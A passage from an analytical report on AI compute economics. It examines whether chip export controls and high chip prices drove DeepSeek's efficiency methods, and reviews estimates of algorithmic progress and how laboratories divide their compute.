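The controls had large gaps. Dylan Patel says that in 2026 China still relied mostly on smuggled chips, chips that TSMC had unknowingly made for Huawei through other customers, and memory from Samsung. Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Thailand.

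By late 2026, part of the shortage was the Chinese government's choice. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the government, which wants companies to depend less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and cooling, they would need over 800 megawatts of power, several times what most leading Chinese laboratories have. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026 and then stopped shipping them.

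### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory founded in 2023 by the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng, is the main example because it publishes its methods in unusual detail. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes four main ways to save compute or memory.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention saves memory by shrinking the key-value cache. A model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer so that its attention layers don't have to repeat work for each new token. In a long conversation, this cache can fill a chip's memory and limit how many users the chip can serve. DeepSeek's layers compress the keys and values into one short list and store only that, and the model recovers what it needs from it. Each layer of V3 stores 576 numbers per token, about 57 times fewer than the 32,768 that a standard attention layer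 of its size would store. Many developers already shared keys and values between parts of a layer, which would have cut the number to about 2,000, so the saving over common practice was roughly fourfold.

V3's mixture-of-experts design saves multiplications by using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. In most layers, each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that is always active. If too many tokens go to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowered an expert's routing score whenever it was overloaded and raised it when it was underused. This adjustment changes which experts receive a token but not how heavily their outputs are weighted.

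DeepSeek had already used both methods in V2, which it released in May 2024. The V2 paper compares that model with an earlier DeepSeek model that used all of its 67 billion parameters for every token. V2 has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion per token. It needed 172,800 H800 GPU hours to train on a trillion tokens, 42.5% fewer than the 300,600 the older model needed. Its key-value cache was 93.3% smaller, and it could generate up to 5.76 times as many tokens per second.

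For V3, DeepSeek also trained in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit number covers only a narrow range of values, so one very large number can make the others that share its scale lose most of their precision. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, which limited this loss to the group containing the large number. Because DeepSeek found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up results, it regularly moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

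Finally, DeepSeek tuned communication to the H800's slow links. It trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips, eight to a machine. Chips in the same machine could exchange 160 gigabytes a second, but chips in different machines could exchange only 50. Because a token's experts can be on different machines, sending data took about as long as calculating, and a chip that did one after the other would have wasted half its time. DeepSeek dealt with this in several steps:

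1. It split the work so that a chip could calculate one part while exchanging data for another.
2. It let each token visit at most four machines.
3. It sent the token to each machine only once over the slow network, then passed it to the right chips over the faster links inside.
4. It set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle the traffic.

Comparing the two papers gives a rough estimate of the combined effect of the last two methods. V3 uses about 1.8 times as many parameters per token as V2, but DeepSeek trained it with 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, only 4% more than for V2. Each chip-hour therefore did about 1.7 times as much work. Even so, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, V3's training used only about 17% of the H800's peak 8-bit speed, which is not far above Olson's figure for American companies.

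### What the $5.6 million paid for

The reported cost of training V3, about $5.6 million, helped send Nvidia's shares down in January 2025. The figure is 2.788 million H800 GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The main training run took almost all of those hours. Training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 hours, and the final stage, which turns the model into a useful assistant, took 5,000.

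DeepSeek's report states that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. If an H800 cost as much as an H100 did in 2023, the 2,048 chips cost about $61 million. Dylan Patel estimates that a leading laboratory uses about half of its compute for research and a tenth for developing the models it releases. If DeepSeek divided its compute in the same way, research and training for V3 together cost about $33 million.

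DeepSeek's calculation assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour, about what an H100 rented for in 2024, so it includes no premium for scarce chips. If an additional chip-hour was worth much more than $2 to DeepSeek, the official cost of V3 understates what the company gave up to train it.

### Newer models and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek has since concentrated on long texts, which AI agents produce in large quantities. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion per token. Some of its attention layers merge the cached entries for neighbouring tokens and attend only to the most relevant merged entries. Others merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to all the entries. With a million tokens of text, V4 needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed.

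Despite its savings, DeepSeek used about three times as many operations for V4's main training run as for V3's, by the same six-operations estimate. Rhodium Group had predicted in early 2025 that developers outside China would also use DeepSeek's methods to build larger models instead of cutting their compute budgets.

In July 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) calls it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best model that anyone can download.

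Chinese developers have also worked hard to use Huawei's Ascend chips. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes these with older lithography machines because China cannot buy the most advanced ones. It prints a layer in several passes, which ruins more chips. Rhodium Group cites press reports that the share of Ascend chips that work rose from 20% to 40% in about a year.

Huawei's chips are further along in inference than in training. DeepSeek already serves its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips and has published the code it uses, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But Feng reported in June 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training (*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). That month, a team led by Huawei said it had used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to complete the later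 stages of training for DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, which are much smaller than the main training run (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*).

DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the story to a Chinese financial newspaper that cited unnamed industry sources.

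This work makes a substitute more useful, as the new gins did for Indian cotton, but it does not necessarily reduce the compute a model needs. Some methods do both. DeepSeek wrote a program for V4 that calculates and exchanges data at the same time, and found that it made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast across tests on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips.

### The gaps in compute and capability

In August 2026 Dylan Patel estimated that the leading Chinese laboratories each had 100 to 200 megawatts of compute at most, apart from ByteDance, which had much more. He expected Anthropic and OpenAI each to have over 5,000 megawatts by the end of the year, at least 25 times as much. China's share of the world's new AI computing power, measured in watts, was 30% to 35% in 2022 and below 10% by 2026. Its domestic chips also do less work per watt than Nvidia's.

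The capability gap looks much smaller on some measures. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. A Mozilla report put the best downloadable Chinese models four months behind the best American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The gap between Chinese and American models is wide on other measures. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested how well Kimi K3 could find and exploit software weaknesses (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. American laboratories also had not released some of their best models, so comparisons of public models probably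 understate their lead.

A gap of a few months is surprisingly small. If a frontier laboratory's compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, its effective compute grows ninefold a year. A laboratory with equally good methods but one twenty-fifth of the compute would then be about a year and a half behind.

But comparing total compute is misleading. Patel estimates that Anthropic's main training run for its Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, because most of the company's compute went to research and customers. If a Chinese laboratory used 50 megawatts for a similar run, it would have only a fourfold disadvantage in that run, and by the same calculation it would be seven to eight months behind. Most of the apparent Chinese advantage in efficiency would then disappear, and distillation or favourable benchmarks could account for the rest.

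Differences in funding also contribute to the compute gap, alongside the controls. Patel points out that American investors are more willing to put large sums into AI startups. A Chinese laboratory that lacks money is in much the same position as one facing high chip prices, unlike a laboratory that has money but cannot get chips.

### Evidence that scarcity led to the savings

The timing of DeepSeek's releases is consistent with export controls pushing it toward methods that need less compute. It released V2 nineteen months after the first controls and V3 fourteen months after the ban on the H800. Meta used 30.8 million H100 hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 in about one-eleventh as many hours, on chips with slower connections between them, and V3 did better on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report.

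In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang also said that the ban on advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem, and that money never had been. He estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to reach the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model design and training, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. DeepSeek aimed to keep closing these gaps. His remarks show a clear motive to save compute, but also suggest that Chinese developers started well behind and had a lot to copy.

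V3's design provides more specific evidence. The H800's weakness was slow communication between chips, so if that weakness caused the savings, V3's methods should address it.

| Method | What it mainly saves | Effect on the H800's slow links |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | Memory | Little effect, since the H800 has as much memory as the H100 |
| Mixture of experts | Multiplications | Makes them a bigger problem, since tokens must travel between chips |
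| 8-bit training | Calculation time and memory | Helps somewhat, since 8-bit data are smaller |
| Tuned communication | Waiting time | Addresses them directly |

DeepSeek very likely tuned communication between its chips in response to the export controls. It gave up 15% of each chip's processing units to manage traffic, which engineers with ordinary H100s would have had less reason to do. DeepSeek continued this work with V4. It calculated that one gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, and it advised chip designers not to keep increasing link speed beyond that ratio.

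However, much of this tuning only recovered performance that the controls had taken away, so a developer with full-speed links would gain less from it. Such a developer would still gain something, because the H800 restrictions did not affect the slower connections between machines, which were also common in American data centres.

The other methods let DeepSeek do more with each chip, so they could be responses to a general chip shortage. But any developer that paid for its own compute had a reason to want them.

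### Other explanations for DeepSeek's efficiency

V3's training cost was close to what the existing trend in algorithmic efficiency would have predicted, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2025 essay. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older and stronger Anthropic model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million and was eight or nine months older than V3, and efficiency triples every year, an equally good model would have cost about $14 million by the time DeepSeek trained V3. Amodei guessed that a model with V3's weaker performance would need about half as much compute, which lowers the expected cost to $7 million. DeepSeek's figure was $5.6 million. Amodei supports export controls and competes with DeepSeek, and his inputs are rough, but they imply only a small saving beyond the trend that the controls could explain.

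American companies with plenty of chips had already developed many of the same ideas. Google researchers published important work on mixture-of-experts models in 2017 and 2021, and researchers at Nvidia and Microsoft had worked on 8-bit training before DeepSeek's V3. Meta's Llama 3.1 is a poor guide to American practice because it used all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. OpenAI and Anthropic publish few details of their methods, so outsiders can easily mistake DeepSeek's openness for a lead in efficiency.

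DeepSeek was also less short of chips than one might expect under the controls. Liang's hedge fund had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the first controls, and Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally until October 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and the fund had access to about 50,000 chips from the H100's generation, many of them the weaker H20. If that estimate is right, V3's training run used only about 4% of those chips, but other estimates vary widely.

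The hedge fund was already economising when its engineers built the A100 cluster from cheaper versions of Nvidia's hardware. They later reported that the cluster performed nearly as well as Nvidia's own systems at about half the cost. Liang also told 36Kr that latent attention began with a young researcher's personal interest in how attention designs had evolved. The company then assigned a team to the idea for several months. Scarcity may have made DeepSeek more willing to pay for that team, but it did not obviously produce the idea.

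Followers also have an advantage over leaders because they know what has worked. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later at about 4% of o1's price. DeepSeek had to work out most of the details itself, but it already knew from o1 that the approach was worth trying.

Followers can gain even more from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling its models in February 2026. A developer that does this gets part of the benefit of American compute without counting it in its own costs. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek, and it is unclear how much Chinese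 models gained.

Ideas also move in both directions between the United States and China. In 2024, the American researcher Keller Jordan and others introduced Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters during training. Moonshot adapted it to large models and reported that it needed about half the compute of the standard method. DeepSeek then used Muon to train V4, and American developers could adopt it too.

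Finally, the controls applied to every Chinese developer, but few produced a model comparable to V3. If a shortage of chips were enough to make developers efficient, more of them should have done so. DeepSeek had unusual staff, a patient owner and years of experience with large clusters, and it might have been efficient without any controls. Liang founded DeepSeek after the first controls, so its efficiency before and after them cannot be compared.

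The controls probably caused much of DeepSeek's communication tuning and its work on Huawei's chips, but the evidence that they caused its better algorithms is weak.

### A comparison that could settle the dispute

A convincing test would measure how much compute each developer's methods need to reach the same result, and whether that compute fell faster for the developers that the controls hit hardest. Researchers could run each published training method on the same chips with the same data, then test the models on new questions. That would remove the effects of distillation, better data and tuning for particular hardware. Repeating the test on each developer's own chips would show how much the hardware tuning added.

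The comparison group should include developers outside China with similar budgets. The French company Mistral, for example, has far less compute than OpenAI but can buy any chip it can afford. Researchers could also compare Chinese developers with one another, just as Alfaro and colleagues compared industries that used different amounts of the rare earths. ByteDance has much more compute than DeepSeek or Moonshot, so the controls should have put less pressure on it.

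| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Scarcity caused the savings | The methods of the most restricted developers improve faster after each tightening of the controls |
| Chinese developers followed the general trend | Their methods improve about as fast as those of similar developers abroad |
| They mostly distilled American models | Their released models score well, but their methods do much worse without American outputs |

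Using DeepSeek's published methods for this test would require American developers to reveal theirs too. A comparison within China would avoid that problem, and the November 2026 rule may make one possible. From February 2027, the rule could cut off Chinese developers that rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, while having little direct effect on those that already use Huawei's chips at home. If the developers that were cut off then improved their algorithms faster than the Huawei users did, that would be better evidence for induced innovation than anything in DeepSeek's history so far.

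## How much efficiency research itself depends on compute

Most estimates suggest that developers need several times less compute each year to reach a given capability. Much of that gain probably came from applying a few older ideas with ever more compute. Leading laboratories also use more compute to test new ideas than for the final training of released models.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

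Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much training compute a better method saves. If the method reaches the same result with a third of the compute, they call this a compute-equivalent gain of three. The result may be a benchmark score or the model's loss, its average error in predicting text it has not seen.

Most estimates come from records of released models. One approach is to pick a level of performance and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell. Few models reach any given level, so a single pair of models can distort the estimate. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve more than 200 million-fold in a year.

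Another approach fits one equation to many models, relating their performance to compute and release date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this for models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold over the period. But their equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that because of this assumption, efficiency could have grown as much as nine times more slowly than they estimated.

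Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked from benchmark scores instead of loss:

1. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using the models' scores on 38 benchmarks.
2. Meta trained each of three generations of its Llama models in several sizes with the same methods. Comparing the sizes showed how much compute alone adds: about 0.39 points for ten times the compute, or 0.168 for each unit of its natural logarithm.
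3. Frontier models gained a further 0.297 points a year that extra compute could not explain.
4. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

The answer depends heavily on the second step. With Llama 2 alone it would be fourfold, and with Llama 3.1 alone 20-fold.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) infers efficiency from the falling price of AI answers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses small models trained with old and new designs. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) uses small models trained with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. The table also includes two estimates collected in Ho's newsletter, one by Aaron Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

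| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | One equation for models of 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Scher (2025) | Falling compute at fixed performance | 16× | 2–200× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | One equation for many models | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark scale | 6× | 1–50× |
| *The Price of Progress* (2026) | Inference prices of open models | 3× | 1.4–7.9× |
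| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| Patel and Han (2026) | Small experiments, not extrapolated | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |

The narrow ranges at the bottom are misleading because one reflects only a change in a single assumption, and the other leaves out most of the uncertainty about how well each model was tuned. The two experimental studies also leave out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Ho's best guess for all training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold.

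### Separating algorithms from hardware and sellers' margins

The price of an AI answer can fall because chips get cheaper, because AI companies accept lower margins, or because models need less compute. *The Price of Progress* tries to isolate the last of these. It combines token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the cost of running the full benchmark. It then estimates how fast that cost fell for a given score.

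The paper analyzes open models separately to exclude the effect of changes in sellers' margins. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The paper then adjusts for a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs. The table shows the calculation for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and for a mathematics test modelled on an American competition.

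| | GPQA Diamond | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in price, all models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Yearly fall in price, open models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Difference, attributed to sellers' margins | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Open models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The margins in this calculation belong to companies that sell AI services. Nvidia's margin is part of the hardware cost, and if it stays constant it has no effect on the result.

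The remaining threefold gain also includes savings from software tuning and distillation, and its size depends on the hardware adjustment. A 30% annual fall in hardware costs implies that performance per dollar rises by 43% a year. If it rose by 91% instead, as Epoch AI found for 2025, the gain on GPQA Diamond would be 2.4-fold.

The estimate also covers only models that beat earlier ones on price or score. Among all open models, the price for a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of 1.2 a year, which is less than the assumed fall in hardware costs. According to the paper, this is because developers designed many of these models for other purposes, such as speed.

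### Two innovations that gained from growing compute

The 22,000-fold gain is hard to account for with a list of individual inventions. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model to see how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Going from an old design to a modern one reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

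They found a larger effect when they varied the amount of compute. Before 2017, the standard language model was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The transformer, introduced by Google researchers that year, compares tokens with one another directly. With ten times the compute, the part of the loss that training can remove fell by about 19% for a transformer and 14% for an LSTM. By these figures, an LSTM needs about 24 times the compute to match the transformer's improvement from ten times the compute, so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase.

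An innovation is scale-dependent if its advantage grows in this way. Another example is a change in how developers divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. A 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan and colleagues implied that with ten times the compute, a developer should use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times. Following Kaplan's advice wastes little compute on small models but becomes more wasteful as models grow.

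Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023. Since gains multiply, they measured each innovation's share by the logarithm of its gain.

| Innovation | Efficiency gain | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
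| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent innovations thus account for 88% of the extrapolated total. Much of the measured progress did not require a steady supply of new ideas. If a developer kept the same modern design while its training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend, its algorithmic efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but would not rise when measured against an ordinary transformer.

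Rapid efficiency gains in the past are therefore weak evidence that expensive chips encouraged invention, because cheaper chips could have produced some of the same measured gains by letting developers train larger models. Expensive compute also makes innovations that depend on scale less useful, though the effect is small for realistic price changes. A developer that buys 13% less compute loses about 5% of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, and would lose more than half with only a tenth of the compute.

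However, the extrapolation is very long. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. If the difference between the two designs' scaling rates were 25% smaller, the total gain would fall to 485-fold; if it were 25% larger, the gain would rise to almost 36,000-fold. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, which could exaggerate the gap.

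Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than the table implies. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) cites two studies that estimate gains of 7-fold and 20-fold at large scales, with the advantage still growing. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Tillman calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had been fixed at 10¹⁸ operations.

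### Better data

Developers can also reduce the compute they need by training on better text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that this explains most of the measured gain in efficiency, because developers replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered and often machine-written text. Millidge acknowledges that new algorithms, such as DeepSeek's latent attention and the Muon training method, have recently begun to contribute more.

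Patel and Han tested the idea directly by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, while better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The combined gain was about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give.

Better data may help frontier models less than smaller ones. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one can learn from almost anything. A developer that filters too strictly also has to repeat the same text many times during training. Many improvements in model design kept large training runs stable or made them fit in memory, and these benefits barely show up in small experiments.

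Developers who want to save compute because chips are expensive may spend more on data instead of algorithms, because hiring experts to write or check training examples requires little compute. But generating text with a large model requires a lot, and researchers still have to train models to find out whether a dataset is better.

### How much compute new ideas needed

An innovation that works best at large scale may have begun in a small experiment. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute identified 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He then estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

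The transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight GPUs. At 40% of its peak speed, a single H100 could repeat that work in about 28 hours, for less than $60 at $2 an hour. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, since they perform the same calculation faster and researchers can check the result directly. Some of these still needed many chips at once. The experiments for ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training across machines, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

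Peter Barnett then simulated limits on compute by counting how many innovations would have been possible under them. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. On this evidence, a 15% rise in chip prices would have stopped very few of the innovations.

But the experiments are getting larger. Excluding innovations that needed almost no training, the number of operations used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than performance per dollar. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $1.4 million on H100s at the same speed and rent as before.

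These figures leave out failed experiments, earlier research, later tests at full scale, and the unpublished work of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the other hand, the simulation assumes that researchers would not have adapted to a limit by running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones sooner. Peter Barnett thinks scarcity might also lead them to inventions that need less compute to develop, which is close to the argument for induced innovation.

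Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab were less optimistic. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes their tests of several improvements on a model with about 165 million parameters. Three of these, which the team classed as useful at any scale, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. From published work, the team estimated that the transformer and other advances that depend on large amounts of compute could reduce it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more. Josephson concludes that the most valuable improvements need a lot of compute to develop and validate, so restrictions on chips would slow their discovery.

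The experiments do not establish that conclusion. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model uses when it answers questions, was the only method the team tested that was supposed to need large scale. The team measured training loss, which this method is not meant to improve. An engineer can calculate its memory saving on paper for a model of any size. The transformer's first experiments were modest, so its inventors did not need frontier compute to find it, even if later developers needed far more to get its full benefit.

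Researchers can most easily recognise a good method in small experiments if its advantage grows predictably with scale. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones. Expensive compute probably delays the tests that separate good methods from bad ones more than it stops researchers from thinking of methods.

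### Replacing experiments with researchers

When compute becomes expensive, a laboratory could hire more researchers and run fewer, better-chosen experiments. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

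Their basic estimate is 2.58, meaning that when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to pay, laboratories use about 2.6% more of it per employee. Because larger models require larger experiments, they then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that a laboratory could afford. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace such experiments at all.

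These estimates imply different responses to higher chip prices. If compute became 9% more expensive, laboratories would use about 20% less of it per researcher under the basic estimate. With an elasticity of zero, they would keep the same ratio of compute to researchers and pay more for the same research.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 yearly observations, and because laboratories rarely disclose their research compute, Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the compute used to train released models. The number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory could run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

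The following example shows what the elasticity means for a laboratory that loses half its research compute. It uses the same kind of equation as Whitfill and Wu and gives researchers and compute equal weight at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Researchers needed to keep the same pace |
|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's basic estimate) | 1.6 times as many |
| 1 | 2 times as many |
| 0.7 (an estimate for American manufacturing) | 2.7 times as many |
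| 0.5 or less | No number would be enough |

Economists and AI researchers mostly discuss this elasticity because it matters in models of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research and a lack of compute might hold them back. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that compute would limit progress less than estimates from manufacturing suggest, because researchers can reorganise their work over time, learn from smaller experiments and stop bad ones early. More efficient algorithms also let them run more experiments at a given capability level on the same chips. Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1.

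Davidson also points out that frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, yet measured algorithmic progress has not slowed. Josephson replies that leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal which methods work at scale. Another possible reply, suggested by Gundlach and colleagues' results, is that growing compute produced much of the measured progress, so the rate could have stayed high even while researchers discovered less.

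As AI systems take over research tasks, a laboratory short of chips could run fewer experiments and fewer AI systems doing research, so it could not easily make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI research labour replaces human labour but leaves a full account of compute's other roles to later work.

### How laboratories divide their compute

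According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI's 2024 compute spending included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research amount spread over several years. These labels are misleading because "training" apparently includes many experimental runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to the final training of released models. Epoch AI found that final training was also a minority of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their compute costs when they went public in January 2026.

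Whitfill and Wu's assumption that experiments receive a third as much spending as final training may also be wrong. It comes from a report of OpenAI's spending on research and training in 2024. If most of that money went to experiments, OpenAI spent more on them than on final training.

Compute for experiments can also grow while compute for final training shrinks. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, but its total spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Final training runs alone are therefore a misleading measure of whether OpenAI was economizing on compute.

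The effect of chip prices on efficiency research depends partly on how much of the research cost is compute. Suppose OpenAI spent $3 billion on research staff in 2025 alongside the $9 billion on compute. Compute would then be 75% of the total, and a small rise in its price would improve the return on a typical project only if the elasticity of demand for compute were below 0.25. The threshold for efficiency research is probably higher, because some of the $9 billion paid for final training and tuning software needs less compute than testing new training methods.

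### Whether progress has followed compute prices

If expensive compute speeds up algorithmic progress, that progress should have become faster when compute became more expensive. AI compute got cheaper from 2022 to 2025, and then the price of renting it rose in 2026. We can't tell from the estimates in the first table whether progress became faster after that, because none gives a separate rate for each year and most end before the increase.

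Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability began to grow almost twice as fast around April 2024, the clearest change in the available data. Compute was still getting cheaper at the time, so the acceleration is the opposite of what induced innovation would predict. But it is weak evidence about the effect of chip prices, because the new models that kept up the faster pace were trained to reason before answering and also used growing amounts of compute. The method also found an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated histories that had none.

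Epoch AI found that each unit of computing capacity did about 1.8 times as much agent work in 2026 as a year earlier, which is consistent with a response to higher rents. But there is no comparable figure for an earlier year when rents were falling.

Existing data are too imprecise to show an effect of the expected size. If the server price rise for 2027 increased efficiency research by 3%, as the response of energy patents would suggest, and progress sped up in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would become about 3.1-fold. But the GPQA Diamond estimate in *The Price of Progress* has a 90% confidence interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. Detecting the difference by that method would take hundreds of times as many independent observations.

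Researchers could do better with a version of Patel and Han's experiment that tests each new method at the same few compute budgets, so that larger training runs would not count as algorithmic progress. They could then compare Google with companies that mostly rent Nvidia chips, just as the test proposed for Chinese developers compares companies in different positions. Even with access to these companies' unpublished methods, a response of a few percent would be hard to detect.

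## What chip margins do to the pace of AI capability growth

A large cut in Nvidia's margin would bring AI progress forward by a few months at most, and only if suppliers could make more chips. A high margin could also speed up progress, but only if developers responded with far more efficiency research than past price rises for other inputs have prompted.

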